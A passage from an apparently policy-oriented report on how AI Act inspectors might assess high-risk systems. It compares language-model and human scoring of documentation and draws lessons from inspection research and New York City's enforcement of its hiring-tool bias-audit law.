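Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for shuffled scores. The readers' alpha was 0.651, so they disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

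The three readers disagreed most about an excerpt on how a credit-scoring system managed its risks. One scored it 1 and the other two scored it 5. An authority that assigns each file to a single inspector would not notice such a disagreement, and whether the provider passed would depend on which inspector got the file.

Much of the disagreement came from two readers. One leaned low by 0.917 points and the other leaned high by 0.600, so they were about a point and a half apart on a five-point scale. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in the main results to avoid excluding anyone after seeing the answers. This is fairly good news for a supervisor, because a steady leaning is easier to detect than random scatter. If everyone in an office scores the same few files, the strict and lenient inspectors will stand out. The supervisor can't tell from the scores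 alone who should change, because the strictest reader may have understood the law best.

One excerpt shows how readers can notice the same fault and still score it differently. The provider of a fictional traffic-warning system admitted that its data came mostly from wealthy city centres. Outlying districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The provider tried to correct this but did not fully succeed, and it put a warning in the instructions. One reader gave the excerpt a score of 2, and two readers gave it a 3. They had to decide how much credit a provider deserves for disclosing a fault it has not fixed, and Article 10, on data, does not settle that. The reader who gave it a 2 explained that the article has few clear minimum requirements, so a 1 seemed too harsh.

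Article 10 and Article 15, which covers accuracy, produced the most disagreement on average. Both are central to the hiring case, where the inspector has to judge whether the test data covered enough people with employment gaps and whether 70% accuracy for them is acceptable.

Real inspectors could disagree more or less than these readers did. They can question the provider, which might clear up some differences, but they will also choose their own questions and so gather different evidence. A 200-page file also gives them more places to look than an excerpt about one article. None of the readers was a data scientist, and they had no court rulings or harmonised standards on the requirements. The 0.651 figure is therefore a rough starting point for thinking about inspectors, and an authority would have to measure the figure for its own staff.

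### How closely language models matched the readers

Marino and colleagues also had ten language models score the excerpts, with nearly the same instructions. They compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. The table shows the agreement for six models, measured by Cohen's kappa. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. This version penalises large misses more heavily than small ones.

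| Model | Agreement with the median reader | Scored higher than the median | Scored lower than the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The three lowest-ranked models were much too lenient. Telling GPT-4o to be critical made it stricter but no better at distinguishing good excerpts from bad ones. Its average excess over the median fell from 0.458 points to 0.125, and its agreement with the readers fell from 0.775 to 0.722.

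The figures 0.863 and 0.651 can't be compared directly to judge whether the best model was more reliable than the lawyers, because they come from different measures and the median of three people's scores is a steadier benchmark than any one person's. In a fairer test, the researchers used 60 excerpts to check whether a model could replace each of three readers. For each reader, they compared whether the model or that reader came closer to the other two readers' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three readers, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

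These results may overstate how well the models would assess real files, because another language model wrote the excerpts and was told to build a particular violation into most of them. A real provider's file may be vaguer, and its worst fault may be an omission. But much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so a current model would probably do better on the same test.

### Evidence from kitchens and drug factories

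Professional inspectors disagree even when they apply a code they have used for years. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, describes a randomised trial at the health department for Seattle and King County. For more than four months, a randomly chosen half of the department's food inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately, and then discussed their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, even though they were looking at the same kitchen.

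Ho ran the project with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme. Their paper, *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019), reports that inspectors cited major items of the code differently even when they agreed on the risks to food. Much of the variation therefore seems to have arisen when inspectors decided what to write down and under which item, after they had understood the situation. Inspectors of AI systems will face the same choice. One might record the missing results for people with employment gaps as a fault in the data, another might record them as a fault in the accuracy tests, and a third might only mention them to the provider by telephone.

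Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups later carried out on their own. Peer review led inspectors to find 17% to 19% more violations and appeared to reduce the differences between them. The county also used the joint visits to identify the most confusing items and write guidance on them, so the trial does not show how much of the effect came from discussion and how much from the guidance. Ho and Elias note that inspectors still differed substantially afterwards.

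The same inspector can also be stricter at some times than at others. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found, across thousands of food inspections, that inspectors cited more violations when the place they had just visited was in bad or worsening condition. An earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), also reported that inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, and fewer when a visit might make them finish late. Ibanez and Toffel's online supplement lists 5,328 inspections that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second, so later visits are common.

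Familiarity can also make inspectors less attentive. In *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of Florida restaurant inspections, Jin and Lee (2018) found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in strictness. They think inspectors look more carefully the first time.

AI inspectors can leave a file until the next morning, so the end of the working day should affect them less than it affects restaurant inspectors. The order in which they review files could matter as much as the order of restaurant inspections. A mediocre bias test may look respectable after one that the provider plainly made up, or suspicious if the inspector is still annoyed about the fake. Authorities could give a provider's updated file to a different inspector, although that inspector would need time to learn how the system works.

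The closest comparison for technical products is the inspection of drug factories. In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) found considerable differences among the FDA's inspectors and traced them partly to training and experience. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories by 783 inspectors between 1990 and 2003. After controlling for factory and product type, the researchers found that some inspectors were 30% more likely than the median inspector to call for official action, while others were 20% less likely.

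In the draft, a course on sterilisation made inspectors about 26 percentage points more likely to call for official action, while a course on how factories make active ingredients made them about 33 points less likely to do so. The researchers do not explain the decrease. Perhaps inspectors who understand a process stop objecting to practices that look odd but do no harm. If so, an AI authority should not assume that training will make inspectors find more faults, and a fall in findings after a course would not prove that the course had failed.

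Recent practice mattered too. Inspectors with ten inspections in the previous year were 20 percentage points more likely to call for official action than those with five. Inspections from the year before that generally made no clear difference. An AI office that sees only a few high-risk files a year could therefore have trouble keeping its inspectors in practice, even if they have plenty of time for each file.

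These inspectors visited different factories, so the evidence that they disagree is weaker than in King County, where two people visited the same kitchen together. To try to rule out the possibility that strict inspectors got the worst factories, Macher and colleagues also compared inspections of the same factory. Their main findings on training and experience held up.

Manufacturers and inspectors also said that some factories avoided improving their production methods because a new inspector might object to something the last one had accepted. An AI provider might likewise put off retraining a flawed model if the old version has already passed and nobody can predict how the next inspector will judge the new one.

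### Detailed rules or broad standards

More detailed rules seem an obvious remedy. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, define a rule as a requirement to do a particular thing in particular circumstances, and a standard as a requirement to achieve a goal by whatever means. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is therefore a standard, while a duty to report accuracy for every group above a certain size is a rule. Despite their name, the harmonised standards for the AI Act will probably contain many rules in this sense.

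In 1987, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought they were too vague for inspectors to apply consistently, and tested this in 50 homes. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team, without discussing the standards with them, and graded each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability between the nurse's total scores and the team's was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The nurse and the team even gave the same grade for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes.

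The United States had more than 500 federal rules for nursing homes by 1986, and its inspectors agreed with each other far less. In one study, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies between them, but only 8% appeared on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, the second team came a day after the first and cited just 25% of the rules the first had cited. In a third study, both teams visited 13 homes at the same time, and the overlap was 58%.

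After watching 44 American nursing home inspections, Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that the number of rules was the problem. Nobody could remember them all, so inspectors formed a general impression and then searched for rules that fitted it. The number they cited depended on how hard they searched. Inspectors' professions also affected what they noticed, with nurses noticing nursing problems and pharmacists noticing problems with drugs. One team marked every rule on diet as met because the problems looked too serious to check in the time it had. A dietician came two weeks later and found many violations. Australian teams had so few standards that they could discuss the evidence on each one, and they had to explain their grades to the home.

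The contrast between the Australian 0.93 and the American 8% exaggerates the difference, because the first compares total scores while the second counts matching citations. Two American teams might agree that a home was bad but cite different rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that more rules mean more ways to disagree, that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their conclusion could be wrong.

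Broad standards alone evidently do not produce agreement among inspectors. According to the draft by Macher and colleagues, the FDA deliberately gave drug manufacturers only broad requirements, adding detail where necessary, and its inspectors still differed widely. Australia also had a shared understanding of what its standards meant. Industry, unions and consumer groups had helped negotiate them, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. In both Australia and King County, inspectors also discussed particular cases with each other, which may matter more than how the rules are written.

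Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain seven broad requirements, few enough for two inspectors to go through one by one, listing the evidence for and against each. Detailed clauses in harmonised standards will still help with anything an inspector can look up. But if the clauses run into the hundreds, inspectors may cite the ones they know, as the American teams did. A UK government paper on broad and detailed rules links the choice between them to the regulator's expertise.

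When no clause could settle a question, the Australian inspectors could ask the residents. Two inspectors who might never agree on whether the food was nice could still agree on whether the residents liked it. AI inspectors who disagree about human oversight could likewise ask the recruiters who use the tool.

The consistency among Australian inspectors may not have extended across state borders. Braithwaite and Braithwaite measured agreement only within states, and their observations suggested serious inconsistency between them. The EU has 27 countries, more languages and no common training for inspectors comparable to the Australian courses, so a provider could get the same verdict from every inspector in Finland and a different one in Italy.

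### Agreeing and being right

Inspectors can agree and all be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare this to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives everyone the same wrong measurement. The Australian inspections had this weakness. The teams did not watch staff give out medicines, and they consistently missed medication errors. American inspectors did watch, and often found error rates of 10% or more.

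Suppose two inspectors check only whether the hiring tool's file contains an accuracy figure and a signed test report, and both pass the tool. A third asks which group the tool serves worst, finds the 70% accuracy for people with employment gaps, and fails it. Agreement has fallen because the third inspector did the job properly, so an authority that rewarded agreement would discourage that inspector from asking such questions.

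Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe a similar case from an American evaluation. New York State's procedure required inspectors to assess a patient's pressure sore from the medical chart. One inspector also watched the treatment and found that the care was poor and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the resulting disagreement to an inspector "doing more than he/she was instructed to do".

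The scores for language models have the same limitation, because they measure how close a model's rating came to the readers' median. In the credit-scoring case the median was 5. If the reader who gave it a 1 had spotted a real fault, a model that missed the fault and gave a 5 would have earned a perfect mark.

Outside pressure can also push all inspectors in the same direction. When King County began displaying restaurant ratings to the public, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Ho and Elias had independent observers check the kitchens without reporting to the restaurants, and after eighteen months they had found no appreciable change in the risks. The inspectors had apparently become more reluctant to record what they saw.

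An authority can measure consistency by having a second inspector read some files without seeing the first verdict. If the authority examined 140 systems a year at 200 hours each, rereading one file in 20 would take 1,400 hours for seven files, or most of a full-time post. Seven files would be enough to reveal disagreement as frequent as King County's, since the chance of the two inspectors agreeing on all seven would be well under 1%.

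To measure correctness, the authority needs a case to which it already knows the answer. It could commission a small hiring tool built to mark down people with employment gaps, have someone write a convincing file for it, and give both to inspectors with and without technical training. If only the data scientists found the fault, the authority would know which cases to pass to them. If nobody found it, the authority would need a better procedure as well as better training. Authorities in several countries could use the same tool and file, and they have until December 2027 to try this before the first real hiring cases arrive.

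## New York City's hiring-tool law as a test case

New York City has already assigned an agency without AI specialists to enforce an AI rule. Since 5 July 2023, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". She added that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

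In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. Outside reviews of how officials enforce AI rules are rare.

### Duties, penalties and the impact ratio

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

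The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has met its duty to publish, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

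For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have all of the top 20 scores. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

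A bias audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age, disability or employment gaps, so the CV-sorting tool that marks down people with long gaps could get a good result in New York.

### Why a missing bias audit proves nothing

Employers post their own bias audits, and the department keeps no public collection of them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits on the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' finds, the researchers counted 18 employers with a bias audit and 13 with a notice to candidates, including 11 with both.

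The law applies only to some tools, so it does not follow that about 95% of the employers broke it. The department's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, the law does not cover a tool if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60%, but it would if the employer swapped the weights.

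An employer without a posted bias audit might therefore have no tool that the law covers, or it might be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Someone looking at its website cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can establish whether it has complied. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, contacted the employers for the study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

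The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the search took place only four months after enforcement began. Some employers probably posted audits later, but more time would not have revealed the audits that employers chose to withhold. In related interviews, several auditors said that clients had paid for a bias audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see a fine from the city as a smaller risk than publishing figures that rejected applicants could use in court.

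### What the published bias audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 bias audits, 53% of which included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had counted individual ratios instead of audits, and found only nine low ratios out of 386. Both findings can be true because a full bias audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If just 3% of ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about half of such audits would contain at least one.

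Missing data make the ratios less certain. In 83% of the bias audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose another 50 people apply in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejects them, the women's selection rate falls to 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advances all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

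The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real results, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Nobody can learn from such scores how the tool treats people, but an official would need to know where they came from to object.

Anyone who could read a table could spot other problems. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the bias audits. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the most selected group is supposed to be the benchmark. Such a ratio does not prove a violation, because the auditor had often left a small group out of the comparison, but it gives an official a reason to ask for an explanation.

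### What the Comptroller found

The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and tested its complaint system. The fullest published account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and could gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

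The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Fewer than 17 companies may be involved, since one company can have several violations, and nobody has established how many of the violations a full investigation would confirm.

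The companies were unusual because they had published bias audits. They came from lists of such employers compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Reviewing them could show whether the audits were sound, but could not reveal which employers had ignored the law altogether.

The Comptroller blamed the poor reviews on procedural failures. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations, but staff did not use it. The department also had an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but staff did not consult the office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

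Complaints worked no better. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer.

The city received few real complaints. A department spokesperson told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that there had been none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Mayuga said in June 2025 that the number was not significant, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports "very few". The true number may be somewhat higher, because the department failed to log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

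### Separating the causes

| Cause | Effect in New York | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Weak law | Employers could publish a very low ratio and still comply | A minimum ratio or a duty to correct the tool |
| Narrow definition | Tools that counted for less than another criterion escaped | Covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Employer discretion | Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied | A duty to register the tool or explain the exemption |
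| Passive complaint system | Applicants rarely knew what to report, and calls went astray | Checks without a complaint, and trained operators |
| Lack of skill | Staff could have missed unsound data or methods | A specialist to read the bias audits |
| Lack of procedure | Staff left the workbook and the technology office unused | A supervisor who insisted on both |

The law's weakness limited what even perfect enforcement could achieve. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, shows how much a simple bias audit can miss. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers examined each stage of the process, they found an impact ratio for shortlisting of 0.786 in mid-salary jobs and 0.758 in full-time jobs. New York's rules do not settle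 whether a bias audit should cover such stages. They leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

The narrow definition and the employers' discretion help explain why so few bias audits appeared. The city council wrote that a tool must "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and the department defined those words narrowly in its rules. The department's officials therefore helped create the gap that later made enforcement difficult.

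Skill and procedure are the most likely explanations for the results of the review of the 32 companies. These companies had already published bias audits, so the reviewers did not have to find them or wait for a complaint. The weakness of the law does not explain the results either, because the Comptroller's staff applied the same law to the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. It is unclear from the published accounts how many of those violations required statistical knowledge to spot.

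Procedure probably mattered a great deal, because an official needs no training in machine learning to notice a missing date or an outdated bias audit, and a good checklist would cover both. But the procedure could also have failed because staff lacked skill, since those who cannot tell that a method is odd may see no reason to call the technology office.

The department may also have been lenient on purpose. Mayuga described its policy as "an education-first approach". If staff saw their job as helping companies comply, they may have noticed faults without recording them, and hiring a data scientist would not have changed that.

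The department said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Wright and colleagues argue that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement. The department's own review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller at least in part, because the department could check employers' websites without a complaint.

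### What the department promised, and what followed

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how to file a complaint, train staff, track each complaint from start to finish, consult the technology office, and check whether companies renew their bias audits every year. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

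It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the office had found one problem where others found 17. The refusals also leave the main cause of the low complaint numbers in place, since better telephone routing helps only applicants who already suspect the software.

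The department has changed considerably since then. Samuel Levine, formerly a senior official at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, has a new Research and Analytics Division, and counts algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in October that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

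The department has mostly publicised results in more familiar fields. The new division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers. In *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* (2026), the division's leader told Law360 that it would use data analysis to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour rules. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, so the department could ask the same agencies about hiring software.

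The department can evidently act without waiting for complaints when it knows a field well. It is unclear whether it has fined any employer under Local Law 144 since the Comptroller's review. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions by mid-2025, while Timko and Schmidt write that the Comptroller found such actions "rare".

### How far the case applies to the AI Act

New York's failure rate can't be used to predict Europe's because the two laws require different things. The AI Act requires providers to meet standards for data, accuracy and human oversight, whereas Local Law 144 mainly requires employers to measure bias and publish the results. European inspectors can demand technical documentation and test data and can order corrections, while New York's officials reviewed summaries that employers had posted online. An inspector with a full file has a better chance of finding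 a fault, but must read far more and make a harder judgement.

The European law also gives employers less discretion over whether a tool is covered. Wright and colleagues recommend basing coverage on a system's purpose instead of the employer's account of how it uses the output. The AI Act largely does this, so a CV-ranking tool is normally high-risk whichever company buys it. However, the Act restores some discretion by exempting systems that do not materially influence decisions. Providers of tools that score people will find this exemption hard to claim, but a provider whose tool only highlights employment gaps could make much the same argument as a New York employer that gives a score 40% of the weight.

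New York's experience with complaints is more likely to recur in Europe, because rejected applicants there will know just as little about why software ranked them low.

New York's workbook and technology office went unused, and the same could happen to shared specialists in other countries. Germany's competence centre, for instance, can help a state inspector only if the inspector asks. An authority could require inspectors to consult a specialist whenever a file includes test data that did not come from real applicants, so that they would not have to recognise a statistical problem before asking for help.

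The case cannot show whether better enforcement would have reduced discrimination. Columbia News Service reported that some employers stopped using the tools in New York even though the city was hardly enforcing the law. Their applicants may now face recruiters who are fairer or more biased than the software, and no one has to audit the recruiters.

European authorities can at least copy the Comptroller's easiest test. Before the rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027, an authority could ask a dozen people to call its public number posing as rejected applicants and see where their complaints end up. The calls would take an afternoon and require no knowledge of AI.

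## When paperwork takes the place of safety

Once complaints reach an authority, it has to show its ministry what its inspectors did with them. The easiest things to report are the numbers of files closed and faults recorded, and after a few years inspectors may be working to improve those figures instead of safety, which is known as goal displacement. The evidence for it comes from other inspectorates and other kinds of safety file.

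### How the means becomes the end

*Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957) reprints the 1940 essay that made the idea famous. One of the essay's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Byrd's expedition took him out of the country, so officials refused him his citizenship papers. He had sailed on an American-flagged ship and lived at an American base on land the United States had a claim to, but the naturalisation bureau said it could not treat the base as American soil without intruding on a question of international law.

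Merton traced such failures to the way an office makes its staff reliable. Staff learn to follow the rules so strictly that they cannot adapt to a case the rules were not written for, and the habits that usually make the office efficient then make it fail. Promotion by seniority and a secure pension strengthen these habits by rewarding caution. An inspector of AI systems with the same habits might disregard a provider's useful test on employment gaps because the form has no heading for it, and pass a rival that filled in the whole form.

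The sociologist Peter Blau described a more calculating version in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). Each investigator in a US federal agency that enforced the law on businesses had a quota of eight cases a month. Those who were short towards the end of the month picked quick cases and saved the long ones for later, so they scheduled cases by length rather than urgency.

Blau's investigators didn't value the quota of eight for its own sake, but it gave them a reason to leave cases they knew were urgent. An authority with this problem should change the quota, whereas one with officials like those in Balchen's case has to make it safe for them to deviate from the form.

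### What happens when a ministry counts inspections

*Goal displacement* (Bohte and Meier, 2000) notes that an agency's outputs, such as inspections, are easier to measure than its effect on society, such as preventing discrimination at work. Bohte and Meier studied Texas, where the state judged schools by pupils' results on a standardised test but let schools exempt some pupils. A school could improve its results by exempting pupils who were likely to fail. Bohte and Meier used exemptions as a sign of cheating and linked them to scarce resources and heavy demands. Some pupils had good reasons to miss the test, so a high exemption rate does not prove that a particular school cheated. An AI authority under pressure to close complaints within 90 days could similarly relabel difficult ones as general enquiries.

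The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, came to the same conclusion about its own inspectors. Kapust (2019) wrote in a memo to its regional offices, *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, that using the number of completed inspections as a main measure had given staff an unintended incentive to choose less demanding ones. The statute sets no quota, but the number of inspections had always been an important measure, according to the accompanying white paper (OSHA, 2019).

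In 2015 the agency began giving some inspections more credit, mainly according to how long they took. It then decided that time was a poor guide to their value, and from the 2020 financial year it used these weights:

| Kind of inspection | Credit |
|---|---|
| Criminal and other "significant" cases | 7 |
| After a death or catastrophe; chemical plants | 5 |
| Planned inspections for leading causes of death, such as falls | 3 |
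| Planned inspections for other priority hazards, such as heat | 2 |
| Everything else | 1 |

Weights reduce the incentive to choose easy work but may not remove it. If a criminal case took 20 times as long as a routine inspection, an office could still earn almost three times as much credit by spending that time on routine inspections. Kapust's memo is good evidence that the old count distorted inspectors' choices, but it gives no figures on how much.

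Counting violations instead of visits creates a different problem. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New inspectors will have quotas* reported that Nevada's workplace safety agency told its 41 investigators to find serious, wilful or repeat violations in at least half of their inspections, up from 22%. Investigators could raise that percentage by visiting more dangerous sites, looking harder, or calling the same loose handrail "serious", and the figure wouldn't show which they had done. The national average was reportedly 79%, so Nevada's inspectors may have been too lenient, and the quota may have done some good.

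Managers of labour inspectors sometimes read the inspectors' case files and also set targets that make them compete. Tidy files satisfy the managers' checks and finishing cases quickly helps with the targets, so inspectors have little reason to spend three weeks on a difficult employer. Kim Loyens wrote about the "perversities and unintended consequences" of such conflicting demands in a Belgian labour inspectorate in a 2013 paper, listed on Utrecht University's *Dr. Kim Loyens*.

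Loyens's fieldwork also shows the limits of control by headquarters. *From Poker Games to Kitchen Tables* (Raaphorst and Loyens, 2018) describes 18 months of observation in four Flemish offices and interviews with 18 inspectors and four managers. When headquarters introduced guidelines to make decisions more consistent, some experienced inspectors carried on as before. One of them, quoted in *Strict Enforcement or Responsive Regulation?* (Loyens, Schott and Steen, 2019), laughed that Brussels had been trying for years to reduce inspectors' discretion without much effect on the work.

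Belgian food inspectors had less room to resist. Loyens and colleagues report that these inspectors, many with degrees, could only fill in checklists, while back-office staff made the decisions. The inspectors lost motivation, and one spoke of "auto-pilot decision making". But managers had reasons for wanting checklists. In England, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, first encouraged inspectors to adapt to each provider, then scripted their inspections after critics complained of inconsistent decisions.

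*Reform and the inspection encounter*, a study of the Dutch health and safety inspectorate, likewise found that inspectors' own ideas of good inspection helped determine how reforms turned out. A new AI authority will have no veteran inspectors with such ideas. Its inspectors will learn what an inspection is from their first checklist, so they are probably more likely than the Flemish inspectors to mistake completing the checklist for doing the job.

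### Companies that comply on paper

Companies also add to the problem when they learn what satisfies their inspectors. *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, draws on some two decades of research on nursing homes in Australia, England and the United States. They found a good deal of what they call ritualism, a term they took from the sociologist Robert Merton. A ritualistic nursing home follows the procedures meant to produce good care but loses sight of the care itself. It might write a policy on falls, train its staff and keep the attendance sheets, but never check whether residents fall less often.

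Ritualism is hard for an inspector to recognise because it looks like cooperation. The home answers letters promptly and has every document ready. An inspector used to companies that hide things may feel relieved and move on to the next case.

The Nimrod Review shows how far this can go. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe because of a decades-old design flaw. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report came out in 2009.

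The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed it for the Ministry of Defence only about a year before the accident. Haddon-Cave called it the best chance anyone had to find the flaw. He concluded that the people involved had wasted that chance by treating the document as a paperwork exercise, because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

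BAE handed over its work in 2004 with more than 40% of the hazards still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave the impression that it had finished. The ministry's project team accepted the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, indicated that it was satisfied although it had not read BAE's reports.

Judging whether fuel could reach the pipe took engineering knowledge, but an inspector without an engineering degree could have counted the open hazards and seen that the document was unfinished. The ministry had plenty of engineers, which suggests that hiring data scientists will not protect an AI authority if everyone already assumes the product is safe. People could easily assume that about a CV-sorting tool with 300 satisfied customers.

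Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having the people who operate the system write them. We can't tell from the accident how often safety cases fail, because there is no public inquiry when an engineer finds a fault while writing a safety case and the aircraft lands safely.

### Why a company can stop at the file

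Companies have less reason to go beyond paperwork if the people who judge them accept it as proof. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws did not specify what a fair employer had to do, so employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. Judges then began to treat these as signs that the employer had not discriminated.

*When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 article by Edelman and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 for cases in which judges inferred fairness from the existence of a policy or procedure without asking whether it worked. Such deference increased over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. Both conditions apply to a rejected job applicant who suspects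 that a hiring algorithm was unfair.

Some of the judges' deference may have been justified, because a grievance procedure can help prevent discrimination. But an AI inspector who cannot evaluate a bias test has even more reason than the judges did to rely on what is visible, such as a risk committee or a quality management certificate. Companies will notice which of these impress inspectors, and consultants will sell them to other companies.

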